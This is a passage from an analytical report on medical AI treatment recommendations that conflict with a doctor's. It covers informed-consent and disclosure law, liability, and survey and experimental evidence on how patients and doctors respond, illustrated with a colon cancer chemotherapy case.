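Judges have used two main standards to decide whether a doctor told a patient enough. Under the professional standard, the doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. Kansas's supreme court set it out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), and many American states still use it. Cohen notes that this standard works badly for new technology, since doctors haven't yet settled on a usual practice. In Hantel and colleagues' survey, most oncologists thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, and a patient's lawyer might cite this as evidence of what reasonable doctors would do. But the survey recorded opinions, and courts using this standard would want to know what doctors actually tell their patients.

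The other standard is based on what the patient needs to know. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had operated on a young man's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about 1%. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes. Her obstetrician didn't tell her that the baby's shoulders had a 9 to 10% chance of getting stuck during a vaginal birth, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would consider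 it significant.

It may seem obvious that the patient-based standard would require the oncologist to mention the tool. Cohen thinks it generally wouldn't, at least in American law, because courts would treat AI like the many other things that influence a doctor's advice. He tests this conclusion against several kinds of older case:

- **A substitute surgeon.** Courts have found a breach of consent when someone other than the agreed surgeon operated. This comparison is stronger if the doctor adopts the AI's recommendation automatically, and weaker if the AI is only one influence.
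- **A financial interest.** Doctors may have to disclose an interest that could distort their judgement. AI is usually meant to help the patient, but the comparison improves if the hospital bought the tool to save money.
- **An inexperienced doctor.** Some courts have required doctors to reveal that they had little experience with a procedure or piece of equipment. Others have required this only when the patient asked.

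Cohen also imagines a doctor who chooses treatments with a Magic 8-Ball, the fortune-telling toy. A reasonable patient would want to know. Cohen thinks an opaque AI tool is closer to aspirin than to the 8-Ball if the doctor has good grounds to believe that it improves decisions, even though the doctor can't explain it. A regulator's approval might provide those grounds. On this view, whether the doctor should tell the patient about the tool depends more on the evidence for it than on its opacity.

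Most of these comparisons concern doctors who rely on a tool without saying so, so they are less help to a patient whose doctor overruled one. If she asks whether an AI recommended the same treatment, though, the oncologist mustn't lie, because Cohen thinks a false answer could be good grounds for a claim. American courts hadn't tested any of this when Justia Verdict discussed it in July 2024. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, considered the law uncertain and suggested developing it around shared decision-making.

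### Does the tool's choice count as a reasonable alternative?

British doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled on who decides which alternatives are reasonable. Neil McCulloch died in 2012 after fluid built up around his heart. His family argued that his cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen with him. She hadn't considered them appropriate, because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear.

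The court sided with the health board. It held that deciding which possible treatments are reasonable is a matter of clinical judgement, and that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. In the judges' example, a doctor knows of ten possible treatments and properly judges four to be reasonable. The doctor must discuss all four, including those they wouldn't choose, but needn't mention the other six.

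Six months of FOLFOX is a reasonable alternative for the woman with colon cancer because her oncologist and other specialists consider it defensible. Her oncologist would therefore have to mention it even if the hospital had no AI tool. A different oncologist might have decided after the final SCOT report that a lower-risk patient shouldn't have six months of treatment. If a responsible body of oncologists agreed, that doctor probably wouldn't have to mention it.

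Suppose instead that the tool had ranked nine months first, which no oncologist at the hospital would consider. Under *McCulloch*, the doctor's duty depends on medical opinion, and software doesn't hold a medical opinion in that sense, so a ranking alone wouldn't make nine months a reasonable alternative. Strong evidence for the ranking might, because it could persuade doctors, and because British courts can reject a professional opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis. If a good trial had shown that patients did better on the tool's unusual recommendations, a doctor who ignored the trial would struggle to defend that decision.

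*McCulloch* is about which treatments a doctor must mention, and it doesn't settle whether the doctor must reveal that a tool ranked one of them first. Under *Montgomery*, that would depend on whether a reasonable patient would consider the ranking significant, or whether the oncologist should realise that this patient would. If the woman has said she wants to hear every opinion about her case, the oncologist should tell her about the ranking.

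Disclosure rules in Chinese law also focus on the patient, according to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026). Article 1219 of the Civil Code requires medical staff to explain a patient's condition and treatment. For surgery and "special" examinations and treatments, which include those that carry certain risks, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and get the patient's explicit consent. Chemotherapy would presumably count as a special treatment.

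Zhang argues that this duty should grow with how independently an AI system works. Doctors needn't say much about software that transcribes notes. If a system gives advice, as the woman's tool does, they should tell the patient that it was involved and that its conclusions are uncertain, and explain and record why they adopted or rejected them. This would explicitly cover the disagreement. But Zhang also expects doctors to explain what data or factors a recommendation was based on, and recognises that this may be impossible with an opaque system. Doctors might respond by protecting themselves with long technical warnings, which would leave patients less able to decide.

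### Rules written for AI and automated decisions

Legislators have begun to require disclosure by law, but few of the new rules would entitle the woman to know more than that her doctors used AI.

| Rule | Would she learn that a tool was used? | Would she learn that it ranked six months first? | Would she learn why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Yes | Not expressly | No |
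| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Only if she dealt with the tool directly | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No, because the tool is a medical device | No | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Probably, if she asked for her data | Probably, if she asked for her data | Only if the decision was fully automated |

Italy's Law 132/2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gives the person concerned the right to be informed about the use of AI technologies in health care. The same article lets AI support treatment choices but always leaves the decision to medical professionals, so an Italian oncologist couldn't treat the ranking as binding.

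The scope of the Italian right is less clear. Article 3 of the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU AI Act, which contains no general duty to tell patients about AI. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), written by Italian doctors and specialists in legal medicine, nevertheless interprets Article 7 as requiring disclosure whenever doctors use AI in a patient's care. The two articles are compatible if Article 3 limits the duties attached to the software and Article 7 gives the patient a right, but Italian courts will have to decide whether to read them that way.

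A Texas law, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending treatment based on a patient's record. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, is narrower and requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI has written for patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The woman's oncologist could satisfy the Texas law by telling her in one sentence that AI was used, without mentioning its ranking.

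The AI Act gives her little help here. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. That would cover a hospital chatbot she talked to, but only her oncologist interacts with the treatment tool. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part AI played in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions, but it applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software for emergency triage. It doesn't cover her tool, because medical software usually counts as high-risk under the Act's separate rules for medical devices. Organisations must also tell people about high-risk systems that help make decisions about them, but that duty is limited to Annex III systems too.

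The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Santangelo and colleagues, the requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI-enabled medical devices from 2 August 2028. They include human oversight, record-keeping and clear information for the hospitals that use a system. These requirements should help the oncologist understand the tool's limits and may indirectly help the woman.

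The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further on explanations, but for a narrower set of decisions. It lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, showing how different data would have changed the result, might be.

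An automated refusal of a phone contract can carry a stronger right to an explanation than six months of chemotherapy, because a doctor makes the decision about chemotherapy. But the doctor's involvement has to be real. In an earlier case about credit scores, the same court treated the score itself as an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. If a hospital's oncologists followed nearly every ranking without much thought, a patient could argue that the tool was making the decisions. The woman can't argue this, because her oncologist overruled the tool. She could still ask for a copy of her personal data, which would probably include any ranking or forecast in her record.

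American device law deals with explanations for the doctor. Under a 2016 statute, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it must let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the statutory test remains. An opaque tool like the one in the running case would fail that test. The hospital could use it only as a regulated device, which is why it needed the regulator's authorisation. Officials examine the opaque product, but the law gives the patient no explanation.

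### Who is liable if the choice turns out badly?

A doctor who follows or overrides a tool remains responsible for the decision. In a negligence claim, the usual question is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done with the same information. Santangelo and colleagues note that the answer will change over time. A doctor may be negligent today for relying on a poorly tested tool, and in future for unreasonably ignoring one that guidelines recommend. Three and six months of FOLFOX are both within accepted practice for the woman, so the oncologist would be fairly safe from a claim over the choice itself. She would have a stronger claim if the oncologist noticed the surprising forecast and did nothing to check it.

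Juries decide many American malpractice cases. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer reported an experiment with 2,000 American adults on how jurors might react to a doctor's use of AI. Participants read an invented case in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended non-standard care, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

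Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied disagreement more directly in 2025 by having participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. Participants tended to be more lenient towards the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. An oncologist who overrides a tool therefore has a practical reason to know how often the tool is wrong.

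Unlike real juries, participants in these experiments did not hear experts, receive instructions from a judge or discuss the case. A missed bleed is also an error in hindsight, whereas three months of chemotherapy could still have been the right choice for a patient who relapses, though jurors might find that hard to accept. Patients rarely sue after a good outcome, so courts will mostly hear cases in which the overridden AI recommendation seems in retrospect to have been correct.

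Proving that the silence caused harm would be difficult. Suppose the oncologist never mentioned the ranking, and the woman relapsed after three months of treatment. She would generally have to show that she, or a reasonable patient, would have chosen six months if she had known, and that six months would probably have prevented the relapse. The tool's forecast was that 30 in 100 patients like her would relapse within three years after the shorter course and 25 after the longer one. Longer treatment would have helped about 5 of those 30, or 17%, far below the usual standard of "more likely than not". English law doesn't compensate patients for losing a smaller chance of a cure, although some American states do.

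A claim about early nerve damage could be easier to prove. Going by the IDEA figures for FOLFOX, the extra three months accounted for about 65% of cases of grade 2 or worse damage among patients treated for six months. If the oncologist followed the tool and explained the risk of nerve damage badly, the woman could more plausibly show that the extra treatment had injured her. The risk of a lawsuit therefore gives the oncologist more reason to explain the side effects properly than to mention the software.

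The developer may be liable too. A revised EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect, or a causal link, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it wouldn't apply to a tool the hospital bought earlier. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025. National law still governs whether the doctor or hospital was at fault.

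Some doctors might hope to transfer responsibility to the patient by telling her about the disagreement and letting her choose. Zhang's proposal would allow this for systems that make decisions jointly with the doctor, if the doctor has explained enough. Santangelo and colleagues argue instead that consent isn't a waiver of liability and that patients shouldn't have to detect a system's defects. Their position is better for the running case, because the woman can accept the known risks of six months of oxaliplatin but can't take responsibility for a wrong number in her record that neither she nor her oncologist checked.

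Santangelo and colleagues advise a doctor who disagrees with an AI to re-examine the patient and the data, get a second human opinion if there is time, follow the clinically justified course, and record the disagreement and the reasons for it. The oncologist's note could later be the only evidence of what the tool ranked first and whether anyone told the woman. Once the AI Act's rules for medical devices apply, hospitals will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, but she might not relapse for three years.

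## What do patients do when the AI and the doctor disagree?

Suppose the oncologist does tell the woman that the tool ranked six months of chemotherapy first. She could follow her oncologist's recommendation, follow the tool's or ask somebody else. Researchers have mostly studied such reactions through surveys, which ask people whether they would believe the doctor or the AI, and vignette experiments. In a vignette experiment, people imagine being the patient in a written case, and the researchers vary a detail to see whether the answers change. There is much less evidence about real patients who faced such a disagreement.

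### Whom patients say they would follow

Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues surveyed 229 patients who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at a hospital in Cologne between February and May 2020 (*Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 2021). Most (144) had been diagnosed with cancer at some point. If the doctor and an AI disagreed about treatment, 146 patients said the doctor's decision should prevail and 8 said the AI's should.

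Of the 229 patients, about 64% chose the doctor, and 75, nearly a third, were undecided or gave no answer. Among the patients who took a side, 94.8% chose the doctor.

The same patients thought AI would be better than doctors at planning treatment according to the latest science (3.96 for AI and 3.71 for doctors on a five-point scale), but that doctors would be better at proposing the appropriate treatment (4.08 for doctors and 3.30 for AI). They seem to have believed that choosing a treatment takes more than knowing the research. The oncologist takes the same view when a patient has talked about her clocks.

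Newer surveys suggest more openness to AI, although they ask different questions. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 men with prostate cancer in November and December 2025. All were on active surveillance, meaning doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. The men imagined that a doctor had confirmed they could either start treatment or continue surveillance, and that an AI then recommended one of the two.

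Only five men dismissed an AI recommendation for treatment, and only four dismissed one for surveillance. But none would have relied on the AI alone to start treatment, and only three would have relied on it alone to continue surveillance. Most would have considered the recommendation, then asked their doctor or done their own research. The men trusted urologists more than AI (median ratings of 8 and 6 out of 10).

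The imagined doctor had no preference, so this isn't quite a disagreement. The men were also an unusual group. Most found the survey through a newsletter about active surveillance, and Chai and colleagues estimate a response rate of 5.5%. Still, differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap between these results and Cologne's. The Cologne patients had to side with the AI or the doctor, or say they didn't know, whereas these men could say they would take the AI's recommendation to their doctor, which many patients would presumably want to do.

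The general public has similarly mixed feelings. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults. Of those surveyed, 56% would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could override it, but only 9% would be comfortable without a doctor's review. People who want their doctor to be able to override the AI want the doctor's decision to prevail when the two disagree, so this result is closer to the Cologne result than it first appears.

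Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports less comfort with AI than Gallup found. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Gallup's question stated that the doctor could overrule the AI, which probably explains much of the difference. In another Pew question, 47% were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did a final review, and 3% were open to AI doing it alone.

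Gallup also surveyed clinicians, and only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson calls this a 20-point gap between doctors and patients, but the 36% is a share of doctors, not their estimate of how many patients would be comfortable. A doctor who guessed that 45% of patients would be comfortable would have been fairly close, but would not have been counted in the 36%.

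Some patients will discover a disagreement themselves, by asking an AI about their treatment before they see the doctor. *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey by Ohio State University's medical centre, in which 25% of 1,007 people said they use AI to compare treatment options or help make a treatment decision. The woman might ask a chatbot about FOLFOX the night before her appointment and get the answer "six months" before her oncologist has mentioned any tool.

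### An imagined lung scan

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) reports an experiment on a disagreement much like the woman's. In April and May 2024, the researchers asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned versions of a scan report and a transcript of a follow-up conversation.

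In three versions, the radiologist found a 7 mm nodule, put the risk of cancer at 1% to 2%, and advised another scan in six months. These versions differed only in the AI's part. One had no AI, one had an AI that agreed with the radiologist, and one had an AI that measured the nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5% to 15%, and recommended more imaging immediately. The fourth version reversed this disagreement, with the radiologist giving the more serious assessment. Participants then chose between a repeat scan in six months and an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan.

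| What participants read | Followed the radiologist | Chose the immediate PET-CT | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone advises waiting | 63.0% | 37.0% | 4.57 |
| Radiologist and AI both advise waiting | 63.3% | 36.7% | 4.55 |
| Radiologist advises waiting, AI advises testing now | 47.9% | 52.1% | 4.01 |
| Radiologist advises testing now, AI advises waiting | 64.5% | 64.5% | 4.63 |

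The radiologist gave exactly the same advice in the first three versions, so the AI's disagreement must have caused the drop from 63% to 47.9%. In the version with that drop, participants also rated the radiologist lower as a provider, at 6.82 out of 10 compared with about 7.5 in the other versions, and were less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends. They did not judge a radiologist less favorably for wanting more testing than the AI recommended, or more favorably for agreeing with the AI.

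Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients may trust AI over the clinician when the AI detects something the clinician did not and recommends more aggressive care. Participants' choices of scan support a weaker claim, that many were unwilling to ignore a warning from either the AI or the radiologist, but gave the radiologist's more weight. Compared with the version without AI, a warning from the AI alone raised the share choosing an immediate PET-CT by about 15 percentage points, while a warning from the radiologist alone, with the AI disagreeing, raised it by about 27 points.

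### People who want more treatment, and people who want less

Part of the explanation is that people differ in how much medical care they generally want. Madanay and colleagues asked participants whether they lean towards waiting or acting, and whether they prefer to do only what is necessary or everything possible. From the answers, they classed 650 participants as "maximizers", who tend to want more care, 302 as "minimizers", who tend to want less, and 654 as neutral.

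Compared with neutral participants, maximizers agreed more with the radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did (by 0.82 points on the six-point scale) and less with the one who recommended less (by 0.47 points). Minimizers agreed less with the radiologist who recommended more testing (by 0.43 points), but not significantly more with the one who recommended less. The radiologist who recommended more testing seemed to avoid lower ratings overall only because the maximizers' higher ratings offset the minimizers' lower ones.

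Surprisingly, minimizers didn't welcome a radiologist's advice to skip a scan. Madanay and colleagues offer two explanations. Minimizers may have considered the AI more accurate and followed it whether that meant having a scan or skipping one, or the mention of a higher cancer risk may have frightened them enough to override their usual preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured neither fear nor how accurate participants thought the AI was.

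The woman's disagreement is in the same direction as the one that hurt the radiologist, because her tool recommends more treatment than her doctor does. Her oncologist should therefore expect the tool's recommendation of six months to have some influence on her, even if nobody can explain it. If she is a maximizer, the ranking may confirm what she already felt.

However, an extra PET-CT provides information, and the participants only had to imagine having one. Three more months of oxaliplatin could numb her fingers, and she might give up a vague preference for doing everything possible once she had discussed that risk. Her general attitude to medicine is also a poor substitute for her views on this particular trade-off. As a clock repairer, she could be a maximizer about scans but a minimizer about anything that might affect her grip on a screwdriver.

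The experiment had other limits. The participants came from an online panel, weren't chosen for their risk of lung cancer, and took eight and a half minutes on average. They weren't told how accurate the AI or the radiologist was. They had no relationship with the radiologist, whereas a patient may have known her oncologist for months. The AI was also less opaque than the bare version of the woman's tool, because it reported a measurement and a level of risk. A recommendation without any figures might have persuaded fewer people.

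### Doubts about the doctor

A smaller experiment found that disagreement can also change what people think of the doctor's effort. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes the Penn State-led research, in which 135 American adults had an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy would suit them and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

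When the AI agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they found the medical question more uncertain and the doctor lazier. Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like. Disagreement caused more uncertainty in people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

It is surprising that participants would see a doctor as lazy when the doctor has just offered a second opinion. Perhaps some assumed that a doctor who disagrees with an AI hasn't looked carefully enough. The researchers think a doctor could counter this by pointing out the disagreement and discussing possible reasons for it, such as an AI trained mostly on patients unlike this one. This advice, which is based on the findings, seems reasonable, but Tutella doesn't describe a test of it. An oncologist using an opaque tool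 would also have to present any such reason as a guess.

Tutella's university news article gives no effect sizes, and the participants rated the doctor but didn't choose a treatment. The results also conflict with the lung experiment on one point, since agreement with the AI helped Dr. Alex but not the radiologist. Therapy for stress and a nodule on a scan are very different cases, and Dr. Alex had also talked with the participants, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

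### Trust falls more than willingness to act

In two other vignette studies from 2026, the doctor used AI but participants were not told of any disagreement. These studies help show how much of the reaction is to AI itself.

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, in which 489 and 570 people imagined four visits to an eye doctor. The AI either only highlighted features of the retinal images or also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, people trusted the medical decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis (5.00 against 5.37 on a seven-point scale), but they were about equally willing to follow the advice (5.42 against 5.62, a difference that could be due to chance).

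The second experiment also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis reduced trust if the doctor saw it together with the images, but not if the doctor had first reached an independent view. Some participants said they worried that a wrong AI output would bias the doctor. Committing to a plan before consulting the tool therefore reassures patients as well as protecting the doctor's judgement. The woman's oncologist did settle on three months first, and could truthfully tell her so.

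Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 American adults in June and July 2024. Participants read about six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy or a colonoscopy. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator, or a doctor with AI. The researchers defined a risk calculator as a tool that can easily explain its prediction because it uses simple maths, and AI as one that can't always explain the rules it used.

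Participants had 35% higher odds of trusting a recommendation from a doctor alone than from a doctor using a risk calculator, and 41% lower odds of trusting one from a doctor using AI. Their odds of being likely to act on the recommendation were only 16% lower with AI than with the calculator. When asked which they would prefer, the largest group chose a doctor with a risk calculator, even though participants had trusted a doctor alone more.

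In both studies, AI reduced trust more clearly than it reduced willingness to follow the advice. This may be because participants had only one recommendation. A patient who somewhat distrusts it will often follow it anyway, because the alternative is to do nothing. The lung experiment offered a second recommendation, and the AI's different recommendation changed what people chose. An oncologist who mentions the tool's ranking gives the woman an alternative to the recommendation she doubts, which can be good if her doubts are reasonable.

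Rossi and colleagues' comparison also suggests that people prefer tools that can provide explanations, but the wording of the definitions may have contributed to this result because "risk calculator" sounds more familiar than "artificial intelligence".

### Whose job is it to judge the tool?

Patients want to know when doctors use AI. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) analyses other questions from Pew's June survey. Among respondents, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over its use. Most (81%) thought they should be told if AI was used for diagnosis. But 56% also wanted to know if AI was scheduling their appointments, so the wish to be told doesn't show that people expect the information to affect a medical decision. Nearly half (46%) weren't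 sure whether providers had ever used AI in their care.

Interviews give a better idea of what patients would do with the information. For *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 patients in the Netherlands and Germany who had an implanted defibrillator or a heart condition that might require one. A defibrillator can save a patient's life by shocking the heart back into rhythm, but it can also cause infections and painful, unnecessary shocks. The patients discussed four scenarios in which AI played a growing part in deciding who should get a defibrillator.

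The patients agreed that doctors should check whether the AI was reliable and understand most of how it worked, but thought it would be too much to expect the same of patients. One compared the AI with a blood test, where a patient can see that a value is below normal without being able to explain what that means. Patients most wanted a record of how the AI had performed and how many patients it had been used for before them. They reached this view, which is close to what Director calls higher-order consent, without drawing on philosophy.

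The patients were divided over whether an AI could provide a second opinion. One man said it couldn't, because a second opinion meant another doctor looking at the same data, and the AI's output was just more data, like a reading from a heart monitor. A woman who had come to doubt whether all her treatments were necessary liked the idea of a computer to "counter the doctor's convictions a little bit". Another woman thought that data favouring the defibrillator would have made her decision simpler.

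That last answer should worry an oncologist slightly. The patient said her own view should still count, but she also imagined the computer removing her doubt. In a preference-sensitive decision, some of that doubt is appropriate because it comes from choosing between two things she cares about.

*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour among prostate cancer patients in Liège, Belgium. Of the 51 who completed a questionnaire, 23 would want AI used in their diagnosis, 23 were uncertain and 5 were unwilling. The researchers then interviewed 16 patients. Some found it hard to understand where an AI's information came from and who had put it there. Some wanted more information so they could stay involved, while others preferred to rely on their doctor. The patients consistently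 held the doctor responsible for the decision.

Both interview studies recruited volunteers, and neither measured how common these opinions are. But patients in both wanted the doctor to judge the tool. Most of the oncologists in Hantel and colleagues' survey, however, weren't confident that they could judge a model's data. If the woman relies on her oncologist to judge the tool and her oncologist leaves the decision to her, it's possible that nobody will judge it.

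### Accuracy or an explanation?

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 on two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public. The jurors heard from experts and then debated whether an AI system should be more accurate or easier to explain. They mostly favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to transplant patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice.

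In the same year, Thomas Ploug, Søren Holm and colleagues published a survey of about 1,000 Danish adults that seems to show the opposite. Participants chose repeatedly between imaginary AI systems that differed in several features, and the researchers calculated how much each feature influenced their choices. Whether a doctor had final responsibility mattered most, accounting for about 47% of the total influence. Explainability came second at about 27%, and accuracy mattered less.

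Differences in how the two studies were designed could explain their different results. The importance of a feature in such a survey depends on how widely it varies among the options. If even the least accurate system is fairly good, participants can choose on other grounds. The jurors also had days to consider the harm that a less accurate system might do, whereas the Danish participants made quick comparisons on a screen. Neither study shows whether the public as a whole prefers accuracy or explanations.

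The men in Chai and colleagues' study also cared about accuracy. More than half (55.5%) said they would trust AI more if it proved more accurate than doctors, but only 31.8% said so if it proved equally accurate. Transparency about how doctors use AI would increase trust for 39.1%. Respondents could select as many answers as they liked, so they didn't have to choose between accuracy and transparency.

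A stroke diagnosis also has a right answer, but a decision that depends on the patient's preferences may not. The jurors might have wanted more explanation if they had considered a tool that ranks treatments.

### What real patients have done

The best-known story about real patients comes from Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon, which in late 2016 became the first South Korean hospital to use Watson for Oncology. In the following months, news outlets reported that patients tended to choose Watson's recommendation when it differed from the doctors'.

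These reports are weak evidence because they seem to be based mainly on what hospital staff told journalists. The tendency they describe could mean 3 patients out of 4 or 60 out of 80. Watson could list several treatments as recommended, so a patient might have moved only from its second choice to its first. The hospital publicised its use of Watson, so it may have attracted patients who already believed in the system. And if the doctors told patients that they considered both treatments acceptable, some patients may have picked the one with extra support from Watson.

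Even so, the story is plausible. It fits the lung experiment, in which about half the participants went against a radiologist who advised less than the AI did. It also doesn't directly contradict the Cologne survey, because a patient can sincerely say in a waiting room that the doctor should prevail, then hesitate when she sees a different plan on a screen.

Other evidence about behaviour is less direct. Zeltzer and colleagues' study of real urgent care visits doesn't show which side the patients would have taken, because the doctors made the decisions. Gallup estimates from a survey of more than 5,500 American adults that about 14 million people have skipped a visit to a health care provider after using AI. Most of them probably had no doctor's plan to reject, and some may not have needed the visit. But only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy, so patients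 with a low opinion of AI evidently don't always disregard it.

None of this research followed patients from a disagreement, through their choice, to its consequences. A hospital could tell a random half of its patients about the tool's ranking to test whether it led them away from their own values, and could also measure what they understood. If patients who heard about the ranking more often chose six months but understood the figures no better, it would be hard to call the ranking useful information.

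The hospital would also have to ask patients whether they regretted their choice, and the answers would depend on when it asked. After a year, many patients who chose six months would have numb hands, but few patients in either group would have relapsed, so the shorter course would look better than it might after three years. A patient who relapses may also regret her choice even if she made it carefully. The fairest comparison would therefore be between everyone who heard about the ranking and everyone who didn't, whichever course they chose.

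## When may a doctor leave the choice to the patient, and how should it be offered?

Suppose the oncologist sees the tool's ranking the day before the woman's appointment. There are six obvious ways to respond:

- keep to the plan of three months
- switch to six months because the tool ranked it first
- order another test, such as a repeat of the blood test after surgery
- ask a colleague or take the case to the tumour board
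- present both courses and recommend one
- present both courses and recommend neither

Ordering a test or asking a colleague only postpones the choice among the other four. Hantel and colleagues didn't distinguish between the last two in their survey, but they are very different for the patient, because she hears what her oncologist thinks in only one of them.

### What doctors say they would do

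Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them about coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. They mostly said they would look for more information, most often by ordering more tests. Others would get a second opinion or review the patient's records and test results, and a few would do nothing more. Leaving the choice to the patient isn't among the common responses listed in the paper.

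The cardiologists also said how confident they would need to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action when the AI disagreed. The average was 69% if they had found disease and the AI hadn't, and 65% if the AI had found disease and they hadn't. These thresholds are fairly low, because a cardiologist who takes no further action when 65% sure that patients have no disease would, by their own estimate, miss disease in about one in three of them.

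Mahdavi and colleagues also examined disagreements in a trial of EchoGo Pro, software that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The software rejected 222 of 854 scans because of poor image quality. When both the software and the cardiologist gave a clear answer, they disagreed on 113 of 625 patients (18%). Disagreement was more common among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known heart disease. So doctors may see disagreements most often in complicated cases, which are already hard to settle.

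The woman's oncologist can copy the cardiologists only in part, because they can often find out whether an artery is narrowed by doing a further test, but no test can show whether six months of chemotherapy would be better for her than three.

In October 2019, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues asked 844 students just starting medical school in Munich what should happen if a doctor and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagreed about treatment (*German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 2022). Most (82.5%) favoured following the doctor, 8.4% favoured following the algorithm, and 30.5% would let the patient choose between them. The students rated each statement separately, and at least 94 must have agreed both with following the doctor and with letting the patient choose. Perhaps they thought the doctor's judgement should count as the medical advice and the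 patient should make the final decision. The respondents had a median age of 19 and hardly any clinical experience, so their answers are best read as first intuitions.

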